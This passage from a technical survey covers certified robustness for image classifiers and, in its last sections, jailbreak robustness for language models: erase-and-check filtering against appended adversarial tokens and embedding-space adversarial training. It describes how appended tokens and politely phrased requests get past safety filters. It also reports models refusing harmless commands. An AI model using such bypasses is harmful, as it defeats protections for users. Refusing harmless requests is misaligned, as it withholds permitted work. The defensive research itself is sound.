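Later methods keep the diffusion model and try to correct its weaknesses. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces some of the lost accuracy to errors in the diffusion model's noise estimate, which make the denoised images slightly different from those the classifier was trained on. The paper trains the classifier to withstand these errors and reports the best certified accuracies yet in the ℓ2 norm on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*,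 Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) guide the denoising according to the input and prove a certificate for the whole sequence of steps. They report gains in both clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

Using the same σ for every image is another weakness. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet tests, σ = 0.25 gave the best result at a radius of 0.5 but could certify nothing at 1.0, because 10,000 samples at that noise level cap the radius at 0.8. Using σ = 1.0 allowed certificates at 3.0 but cut clean accuracy to 60%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does not rely on a single noise level, and again uses diffusion denoisers in the base classifier.

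### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A network has Lipschitz constant L, in the ℓ2 norm, if its list of scores never moves by more than L times as far as the input does:

‖F(x') − F(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x' − x‖ for all x and x'.

Suppose an adversary moves the input by δ, so the scores move by at most L‖δ‖. The most damaging use of that movement is to lower the correct class's score and raise its closest rival's by the same amount a. The scores then move a distance of √2 × a, while the margin falls by 2a. The margin therefore falls by at most √2 × L × ‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change within

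R = margin(x) / (√2 × L).

With scores of 4.1 for "cat" and 2.6 for "dog", the margin is 1.5, so if L = 1 the radius is 1.5/1.41 = 1.06. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the radius, because it multiplies both the margin and L by 100.

A large margin therefore does not prove robustness unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of this work, gives an example from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 at one image, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image.

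Smoothing fits the same framework. If p(x) is the probability that f gives a class on noisy copies of x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any f. The difference between two classes' scores therefore changes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the difference by this rate gives Cohen and colleagues' formula.

### How the layers are constrained

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and for a ReLU it is 1. In an ordinary network the product is usually very large. Twenty layers that can each double a change give a bound of about a million, even if no change to the input is amplified that much.

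The usual solution is to give every layer a constant of 1, preferably with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A layer that shrinks differences would also satisfy the limit, but it would waste some of the margin. Researchers have three main ways to keep the weights orthogonal:

- They add a penalty to the training loss that grows as a matrix departs from orthogonality. This brings the weights close to orthogonal but does not guarantee it.
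- They train unrestricted numbers and convert them to weights with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), which for a 2 by 2 matrix θ always gives a rotation. The conversion adds computation to every training step.
- They change the training step itself, so that it moves along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of leaving it.

Constraining the layers makes certificates quick to compute, but training also has to produce large margins for the certified radii to be large. The loss therefore typically penalises any image whose margin is below √2 × L × ε.

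### LipNeXt

Until recently, most of these networks had at most a few tens of millions of parameters and did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters by updating orthogonal matrices directly. An exact update needs a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. But large networks train with small steps, so the first few terms of its series are accurate enough. A correction at the end of each pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

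The network also has no convolutions, the sliding filters that usually combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel filter with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position in each of four directions and uses orthogonal matrices to mix them.

The results below are certified accuracies in the ℓ2 norm. The CIFAR networks also trained on images from a diffusion model.

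| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | |
| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | | | |
| ImageNet, trained for 1.0 | 2 billion | 41.0% | | | | 22.4% |

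These radii look like ℓ∞ radii but allow much smaller perturbations. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, is too small to allow every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by even one step (1/255).

There is good evidence that larger networks help at a radius of 1.0, where the best earlier Lipschitz network certified 14.2%. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0% as Hu and colleagues made the layers four times as wide. LipNeXt's half-point lead at a radius of 36/255 is much less convincing. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had already reached 40.7% at that radius with the help of generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the lead may be due to chance.

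Smoothing certifies far more images in the ℓ2 norm than limiting sensitivity does. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, Carlini and colleagues used smoothing to certify 54.3% of images, while LipNeXt, which limits sensitivity, certified 22.4%. On CIFAR-10, their network without extra data certified 63.8% at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42.

### What limits Lipschitz networks

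The vision transformers that best withstand attacks on CIFAR-10 rely on attention, which multiplies parts of the input by one another. Like x², whose slope grows without limit, standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

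More training data raises certified accuracy, with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images.

The certificate can also be wrong if L is underestimated. The power method, a common way to estimate how far a layer can stretch a vector, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early can make L too small and the certified radius too large. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this. Brau and colleagues also describe a study by Tobler and others that found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

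LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic and approximate updates, so its layers' Lipschitz constants may slightly exceed 1. If each of 100 layers had a true constant of 1.001 instead of 1, L would be 1.105 and every stated radius would be about 10% too large. Computing a reliable upper bound for each layer once, after training, would resolve this uncertainty.

### The certification routes compared

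The table covers these two routes and the previous section's bounding methods. Scale refers to the largest network or dataset in the studies described.

| Route | Usual norm | Cost per input | Guarantee | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (IBP) | ℓ∞ | About two runs of the network | Certain, but misses some robust inputs | Seven-layer networks on Tiny ImageNet |
| Branch and bound | ℓ∞ | Up to many minutes | Certain, and settles every case given enough time | Seven-layer networks on Tiny ImageNet |
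| Randomized smoothing | ℓ2 | 10,000 to 100,000 runs | For the smoothed classifier, with up to a 0.1% chance of error | 857 million parameters on ImageNet |
| Lipschitz networks | ℓ2 | One run | Certain if L is a true upper bound | 2 billion parameters on ImageNet |

"Certain" here ignores rounding errors, which can invalidate a proof by any of these routes.

With 100,000 unanimous answers, cutting smoothing's chance of error from 0.1% to 0.001% lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.7σ, and 67% more samples would make up the difference. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy barely depended on the confidence level. These results weaken Hu and colleagues' argument that even a 0.1% chance of error makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it would take far more samples. The stronger objection is the number of runs each certificate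 needs, which rules out smoothing for a system that has to certify images as they arrive.

The choice of method usually depends first on the norm, and only then on compute. Smoothing and LipNeXt do well at ℓ2 radii that correspond to very small ℓ∞ radii, so neither is practical for certifying a CIFAR-10 classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Interval bounds, branch and bound, and Lipschitz networks built for the ℓ∞ norm, such as SortNet, are suitable there. For an ℓ2 claim about a large pretrained classifier, smoothing is the only one of the four methods that works without retraining the network or changing its layers, provided a good denoiser is available.

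## Changes that fall outside the chosen set

Suppose a sound verifier has certified a CIFAR-10 photograph at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Raising one colour value by 9/255 moves the image outside the ball, so the certificate no longer applies, although nobody could see the difference. The network may well still classify the image correctly, but the proof gives no reason to expect this, because it bounds the margin only inside the ball. The certificate's practical value depends partly on whether robustness inside one set carries over to changes outside it.

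### How balls in different norms fit together

A proof for one set also covers every set inside it. The largest single change to an image is never more than the straight-line length of the whole change, which is never more than the total of all the changes. At equal radii, the ℓ1 ball therefore lies inside the ℓ2 ball, and the ℓ2 ball inside the ℓ∞ ball. In the other direction the radius has to shrink, by a factor of √d from ℓ1 to ℓ2, and by √d again from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. For CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55.4, the radii are:

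| A proof for this ball | also covers ℓ∞ up to | ℓ2 up to | ℓ1 up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1, 2000/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.14 | 7.84 |

A change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.031, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by only about a seventh of one 8-bit step. But the corners of the same ℓ∞ ball, where every value has moved by the full 8/255, lie at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the whole ℓ∞ ball has that radius, and the ℓ∞ ball fills only about one part in 10^966 of its volume. An adversary limited to that radius could change 300 of the 3,072 values by 0.1 each, more than three times the ℓ∞ limit, and leave the rest unchanged.

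Some everyday changes are far outside all these balls. If a picture has one vertical edge from top to bottom, where the brightness jumps by half the scale, moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes 96 colour values by 0.5 each, which is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ2 length of the change is 4.9, almost ten times the RobustBench limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that people barely notice a shift of one pixel, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms.

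### Whether robustness carries over

Early results suggested that robustness might extend to changes outside the set used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, then attacked it in the ℓ2 norm. It kept good accuracy even at an ℓ2 radius of 4.5, where some of the altered digits could confuse a person.

That result came from PGD attacks. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained the same kind of network in the same way and added attacks that use only the network's decisions, not its gradients. Accuracy fell to 11.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 2. The brightness thresholds in the network's first layer had masked the gradients. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 is too small to lift them over the threshold. An ℓ2 attack can cross it by concentrating the change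 on a few pixels, but PGD has no gradient to follow to find such a change.

For CIFAR-10, Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, tested networks from the ℓ∞ leaderboard at an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. They could fool one leaderboard network on more than 95% of images with changes that are almost invisible in their examples. They also split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as dogs against frogs, and compared TRADES with a classifier that gives each image the class of the nearest training image. The table shows average accuracy on test images:

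| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES against ℓ∞ changes | 92.71% | 73.36% | 27.87% |
| TRADES against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes | 94.36% | 72.58% | 28.62% |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.11% | 58.76% | 52.96% |

Some drop from the second column to the third was certain because the ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ ball, but the drop was 45 points, so very little of the robustness carried over. Hagai and Weiss describe the ℓ2 changes as only slightly different from those in training. This fairly describes how the pictures look, but the radius is 3.5 times the usual ℓ2 limit.

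Their case for the nearest-neighbour classifier is weaker. With two equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer has a robust accuracy of 50%, so the 52.96% that TRADES fails to reach is only about three points better than a constant answer. Their MNIST figures are inconsistent, because the nearest-neighbour classifier scores 85.42% in an ℓ2 ball of radius 8.4 but only 79.40% in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, which lies entirely inside it.

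### Training against several sets at once

Tramèr and Boneh proved that training on every perturbation set that matters can fail even with unlimited data. They used an example from Tsipras and colleagues with one strong feature, which is 1 or −1, and 10,000 weak features, which average 0.03 for the first class and −0.03 for the second.

- An ℓ∞ adversary with a radius of 0.06 takes an input from the first class and shifts all its weak features by −0.06, so that they look like the second class. The strong feature still usually indicates the first class.
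- An ℓ1 adversary with a total budget of 2 takes an input from the second class and flips its strong feature. The weak features still indicate the second class.

The two altered inputs have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier has to give them the same label, which is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two adversaries, its error is at least 50%, no better than always predicting the same label. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small shifts and rotations.

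Photographs are not built like this example, so they also measured the conflict on CIFAR-10. Their ℓ∞ radius was 4/255 and their ℓ1 radius 2000/255, and the spatial set allowed shifts of up to three pixels with rotations of up to 30 degrees. To train against two sets, they searched each one for an adversarial example, then trained either on both examples or only on the one with the higher loss. An image counts as correct only if the network survives the attacks from both sets:

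| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks | ℓ∞ and spatial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Against the other set only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Against both, using both examples | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Against both, using the worse example | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Ceiling if the sets did not conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The ceiling is the accuracy of the weaker of the two specialist networks on its own set. Training against both sets gives an accuracy about five points below that, a moderate drop compared with the collapse of the specialists. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so the sampling error is about three points either way, and the difference between the two combined methods is too small to be meaningful. The networks fitted their training images perfectly, so the drop in accuracy occurs on new images, as it does when training against a single set.

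Results on MNIST were much worse. Separate networks can each resist one of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes well, but a single network trained against all three was only about 50% accurate once the tests included attacks that don't use gradients. Training had again produced thresholds that kept gradient-based attacks from finding the ℓ1 and ℓ2 failures. Adversarial training with PGD can therefore lower its loss by masking gradients, which researchers had thought unlikely with such a strong attack.

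Search time also grows in proportion to the number of sets. With seven steps per search, one set needs about eight gradient calculations per image, two sets about 15 and three about 22. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reduces this time for norm balls by combining the searches. It tries one step in each norm from the current point and keeps whichever raises the loss most. Because the steps all start from the same point, they can share one gradient. This does not work directly for rotations, because they are not small additions to the pixel values.

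A classifier that withstands each set of changes separately may still fail on mixtures of them. For example, an adversary might use half of each allowed change, rotating the picture by up to 15 degrees, shifting it by up to one and a half pixels and adding an ℓ∞ change of 2/255. Mixing two norm balls in this way does not help an adversary against a linear classifier, because the margin at the mixture is an average of the margins at two points that the classifier already gets right. This argument does not hold for rotations. When Tramèr and Boneh used mixtures to attack their best networks trained against both kinds of change, accuracy for ℓ∞ with spatial changes fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. For ℓ∞ with ℓ1 changes, it fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

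### Attacks that nobody trained for

A developer can combine only the perturbation sets that somebody has thought of. Max Kaufmann, Daniel Kang and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests networks on eighteen attacks that fall outside the usual norm balls and are not supposed to be used in training. They found that standard robustness scores were poor predictors of performance on these attacks.

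MultiRobustBench, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. According to Talluri's summary, robustness under the worst attack was below random guessing, even where average robustness had improved. This result depends on the strengths allowed, since a strong enough change can destroy the content of any picture. But the gap between average and worst-case robustness matters at milder settings too. It was 23.5 points in Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 networks across several norms.

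If nobody can list the attacks in advance, another option is to keep updating the model. In 2025 Dai and colleagues proposed continual robust training, which trains an existing network on each new attack as it appears. A penalty on the network's output scores helps it stay resistant to earlier attacks. The team tested more than 100 combinations of attacks, but Talluri notes that all came from a fixed list, so the method guarantees nothing against a new kind of attack. The network is also vulnerable to a new attack until the next update.

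How well such training generalises depends on the type of change. Zimmerli and colleagues laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet50 further, with patterns on half of the images. Its robustness extended to patterns of a new shape but not to new colours. The patterns hardly affected people. Six volunteers each labelled 25 pictures at every opacity and stayed above 93% accuracy throughout.

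Across 36 models, Zimmerli and colleagues also found that larger models were more robust even without special training. The success rate of their attacks was about 13 points lower on average for models with ten times as many parameters, and about three points lower for models trained on ten times as much data. These attacks did not use the models' gradients, so the trend is better evidence about unplanned changes than about an adversary who searches for failures.

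### Attempts to widen the set

**Rotations and translations** take only three numbers to describe, so a tester can come close to checking them all. Shifts of up to three whole pixels in each direction give 49 positions, which combine with 31 angles to make 1,519 images. Testing them all gives an exact result for those images, but not for the angles in between. The set is a fair model of a slightly misplaced camera, but not of a new viewpoint. Transformed images can also contain clues that real images lack. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 tests, rotation left black pixels at the edges, which a network could use to detect the rotation.

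**Patches** allow any change within a small region, such as a sticker on a sign. A 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 2.4% of the values but can have an ℓ2 length of 8.7. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a method in 2020 that proves robustness to patches without any search. The network classifies an image from one narrow vertical band at a time, and each band's prediction counts as one vote. With 32 overlapping bands, each four pixels wide, a patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight. If "cat" gets 22 votes and no other class gets more than five, the patch can at worst reduce "cat" to 14 and raise a rival to 13, so "cat" still wins. The guarantee covers every pattern and position of the patch, but not a larger patch or several separate ones.

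**Perceptual distances** are meant to measure how noticeable a change is to people. In 2020 Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Feizi used the difference between two images' activations inside a neural network as the distance, and trained a model on the worst images they could find within a fixed limit. They tested the model against five attacks that had not been used in training, including changes of colour, small distortions and changes to JPEG data. Its accuracy under the worst of the five was more than double that of the next best model. They also found that the distance agreed well with people's judgements of which changes are visible. However, the evidence for robustness comes only from testing against attacks, and because a neural network computes the distance, it may be small for some visible changes.

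**Learned perturbation sets** start from examples of the real change. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (2020) took pairs of images, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting, and trained a generator g that turns an image x and a short list of numbers z into an altered image. The perturbation set is then

{ g(x, z) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε },

which is a ball again, but in the space of z rather than of pixels. Adversarial training can search over z, and randomized smoothing can certify it by adding noise to z.

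The certificate covers everything the generator can produce within the ball, but not every change of lighting. Wong and Kolter therefore also check, on held-out image pairs, how closely the generator can reproduce the second image from the first using some z inside the ball. A small average error shows that the set resembles the real changes in the collected data. The generator may still be unable to reproduce some changes, including kinds that the data lack, such as a coloured spotlight.

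### The dispute over small balls

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on defences assumes constraints that hardly any real attacker faces. Over fifty of the papers they surveyed assume that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm ball. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example.

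Some real attackers face limits other than staying within a perturbation ball. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep it watchable, but can crop it or film it from a television, because viewers want the stream and will tolerate visible changes. A spammer makes an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone who wants to keep a stop sign from being recognized can knock it over.

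Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which had held up fairly well against attacks within its ball. Their attack could change the background freely but could not touch any pixel within two steps of a bright one, so the digit stayed clear. The network's accuracy was 0%. A larger ball would not have solved this, because a ball big enough to include these images would also include other digits. Drawing randomly placed lines across the image also caused the network to make a mistake, after a median of six tries. This method required no knowledge of the network.

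An attacker may not need to change the image at all. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences the paper reviews lower accuracy on unmodified images, which makes this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this in a separate section he wrote. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that developers should weigh clean and attacked accuracy by how often they expect an attack. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, ordinary training gives 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% under PGD, while adversarial training gives 87.3% and 45.8%. The adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall only if attacks within the ball make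 up more than about 16% of the inputs. The loss of clean accuracy has since shrunk. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer makes fewer errors than an ordinary network that scores 99% on clean images and 0% under attack if attacks make up more than about 4% of the inputs.

The fullest reply is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, 2019). The paper accepts that norm balls are "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but argues that a precise set makes a claim falsifiable. If a defence is said to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, one adversarial example within that distance counts against the claim. An example that is small only in the ℓ∞ norm does not refute the claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical value. A claim of robustness to "realistic changes" is too vague to test in this way.

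Their second argument is that a model that fails within a small ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This follows when the attacker can make any change in the ball, as someone who only has to keep the content recognisable can, because accuracy on the larger set of changes cannot exceed accuracy in the ball. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also call robustness in a ball necessary but not sufficient, and add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

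But progress on a necessary condition does not necessarily help against an attacker who can make other kinds of changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had hoped that solutions for norm balls would generalise, but Gilmer and colleagues report that the best ones optimise the benchmark directly and do not seem to generalise. Tramèr and Boneh's results support this. Training against ℓ∞ changes raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 0% to 71.0%, but accuracy was only 8.7% when the attacker could also rotate and shift the picture.

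Carlini and colleagues rightly argue that a low score within a ball is strong evidence against a model, and that stating the set of perturbations lets others check the claim. But a high score is little evidence of security until someone has shown that the attacker is confined to the ball, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. A developer who makes a security claim therefore has to start from what attackers can do and what resources they need to do it. This isn't necessary for a researcher who uses the ball to study why networks fail or to compare training methods.

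## What takes the place of the ball for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The smallest change to a prompt is to add, remove or replace one token, but the number of such changes is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "Do not take this with alcohol" is a single change that reverses the advice, so even a ball of radius 1 is too large for that prompt. "How long should an egg boil?" and "What is the right cooking time for eggs?" mean the same but share no words. Turning one into the other takes eight single-word changes, so a ball of radius 7 around either question is too small to include the other.

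The required output differs too. An image has one correct class, but a chatbot can respond well to a prompt in thousands of ways. Developers want the reply to have some property, such as refusing a harmful request. If T(x) is the perturbation set of a prompt x, the condition becomes

for all x' in T(x), the model's reply to x' has the required property.

A person or a model has to judge whether a reply has the property. In large tests the judge is usually another model, which makes mistakes.

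### Word substitutions from a list

The closest equivalent to the pixel ball is a list of permitted substitutes for each word. If each of 20 words in a film review may stay or be replaced by any of eight listed synonyms, the set contains 9^20 reviews, or about 10^19. A certificate for this set guarantees that a classifier gives every review in it the same label.

Interval bounds need little change to handle word substitutions. Networks represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, so a verifier can take the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and all its substitutes, then propagate that box through the layers. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues used interval bounds against symbol substitutions in 2019. In 2020, Mao Ye and colleagues published a certificate for substitutions from synonym lists that does not depend on the network's structure.

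The guarantee is useful only if the listed substitutes preserve meaning, which depends on context. "Cool" can replace "cold" in a weather report but not in a description of somebody's manner. The set of allowed changes also leaves out insertions, deletions and changes of word order. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that this makes such certificates useless against people who append text to a harmful request. These people have no reason to hide their changes, and the added text can be longer than the request.

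### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues built a certificate for added tokens. It protects a filter that labels prompts "harmful" or "safe" before they reach the language model. In the simplest form of the certificate, the perturbation set contains every prompt made by adding up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt P. With d = 20 and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible additions.

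The procedure, erase-and-check, needs only 21 runs of the filter:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until 20 tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of the 21 versions.

Suppose someone adds three tokens to P. The version with those tokens erased is P itself, so if the filter flags P, the procedure flags the altered prompt, whatever the three tokens are. The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on unaltered ones, and it can be measured without running an attack.

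Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts from a public collection. DistilBERT, a much smaller network that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test prompts, though by the 3/n rule its miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Without the erasing step, adding 12 tokens chosen by an automated search cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

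Unlike the certified accuracy of an image classifier, these figures do not fall as the perturbation set grows. Instead, the filter can flag more safe prompts, because a safe prompt passes only if the filter accepts every version of it. For example, "How do I shoot a wedding at dusk?" is harmless, but a filter might flag its first five words. Certified accuracy does not count these errors, so a filter that flags everything would score 100% and be useless.

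The number of versions depends on where an adversary may add tokens. For a received prompt of 40 tokens:

| Permitted additions | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 611 |
| Up to 6 single tokens anywhere | about 4.6 million |

If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a safe prompt with an independent probability of 0.1%, the procedure would reject about 2% of safe prompts when checking for additions at the end, 46% when checking for a block anywhere, and practically all when checking for scattered tokens. Real errors are far from independent, and the measured results were much better. For additions at the end, with up to 20 tokens erased, the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. With DistilBERT, it accepted 98.3% for a block of up to 30 tokens anywhere, taking 0.3 seconds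 per prompt on one data-centre chip, and 99.2% for up to six scattered tokens, taking 28 seconds. With Llama 2, accuracy and speed deteriorated badly for blocks longer than about 12 tokens.

The safe prompts in these tests were short, easy requests, such as one for an explanation of supply and demand. They averaged about 14 tokens, so erasing 20 tokens usually removes the whole prompt. A pasted document of several thousand tokens would produce far more versions, each of which could raise a false alarm.

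Erase-and-check gives a stronger guarantee by protecting only against harmful prompts being accepted as safe. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a version of randomized smoothing that takes a majority vote over the same shortened prompts. In the worst case, the filter misses the harm in every version that still contains part of the addition, so a majority vote can certify at most d/2 added tokens. Erase-and-check certifies d, because it rejects a prompt if the filter flags even one version. It doesn't prevent anyone from making a safe prompt look harmful, but a user gains little by getting their own harmless request rejected.

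The certificate covers additions to prompts that the filter already recognises. If someone rewords the request, there is no proof that the filter will recognise the new wording. The certificate also does not cover the language model's reply.

### A ball around the token embeddings

Adversarial training needs an attack on every training example, and searching through token sequences is slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the search to the embeddings, where projected gradient descent works as it does on pixels. Their perturbation set lets the embedding of every token move by up to ε:

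T(x) = { δ : ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i }.

They set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding and used ten search steps.

The objective differs from the min-max objective for images because the attack has a target. For each harmful prompt x, the training data contain a safe reply y, always "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful reply ŷ. The search finds the δ that makes ŷ most likely. Training then minimises the average of

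−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ),

plus the ordinary loss on a set of harmless conversations. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third keeps the model from refusing everything. They call this method CAT, and a variant, CAPO, does without the harmless conversations. CAPO measures how much more strongly the attacked model prefers y to ŷ than the original, unattacked model did, and steers that difference, h, towards a fixed value by minimising (h − 1/(2β))². A model that drifts too far from the original pays a penalty, so it is less likely to collapse into constant refusal.

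CAT takes far less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searches for real tokens. It needs 20 passes through the network per adversarial example, compared with about 2,570 for R2D2. One update of a 7-billion-parameter model took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2.

A guarantee for this set would probably cover no text except the original prompt. The embeddings of real tokens are isolated points, and nearly every point between them corresponds to no text. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is 14 times the largest radius in these experiments. Even a perfect proof for the ball would not apply to a prompt with 20 extra tokens, because the set does not allow the number of tokens to change.

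Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over to real prompts, using three standard attacks that search for text. Both methods considerably improved robustness on average. After training with CAPO, Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, resisted all three attacks on every test prompt. Robustness did not improve when they trained Gemma, a smaller model, in the same way but without the perturbations, so the improvement came from the perturbations and not just from the extra training on refusals. Training with one search step worked about as well as training with ten, although one-step training had collapsed on images.

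These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The tests used 40 harmful prompts, so even if an attack failed on all of them, its true success rate could be as high as 7.5%. One of the three attacks still succeeded often against two of the models trained with CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under one of the text attacks, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of about four models. They note that adaptive attacks had already reached success rates of nearly 100% on widely used models with safety training. Resistance to a few standard attacks is therefore a weak basis for a security claim.

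They also found that refusals could depend on grammar. The harmful prompts in the training data were mostly commands. A model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it likewise refused harmful commands but answered harmful requests phrased politely. They saw similar behaviour in their own models, though CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless commands. Common benchmarks of usefulness miss this problem because they leave out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat. A model can therefore look safe with that formatting and useful without it, even if it is not both at once.

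Later work has tried to close the gap between embeddings and text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some attacks made of real tokens and has a similar running time. It also cites theory and experiments by Fu and colleagues from 2025, in which training against added text of one length protected against added text whose length grows with the square of the training length. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why training on perturbed embeddings helps against real prompts, and uses it to derive an extra loss term. None of this work shows that robustness within the embedding ball guarantees robustness to attacks in text.

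### A ball around the internal activations

The perturbation can also go deeper into the network. Latent adversarial training splits the model into a first part f, which turns the input into internal activations, and a second part g, which turns these into an output. The adversary changes the activations in between:

min over θ of the sum over i of max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ).

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses this method against failures that developers have not found. In the paper's scenario, nobody can tamper with the activations. The idea is that deeper layers represent concepts more compactly than the input does, so a small change to their activations may set off a harmful behaviour even if nobody knows which input would.

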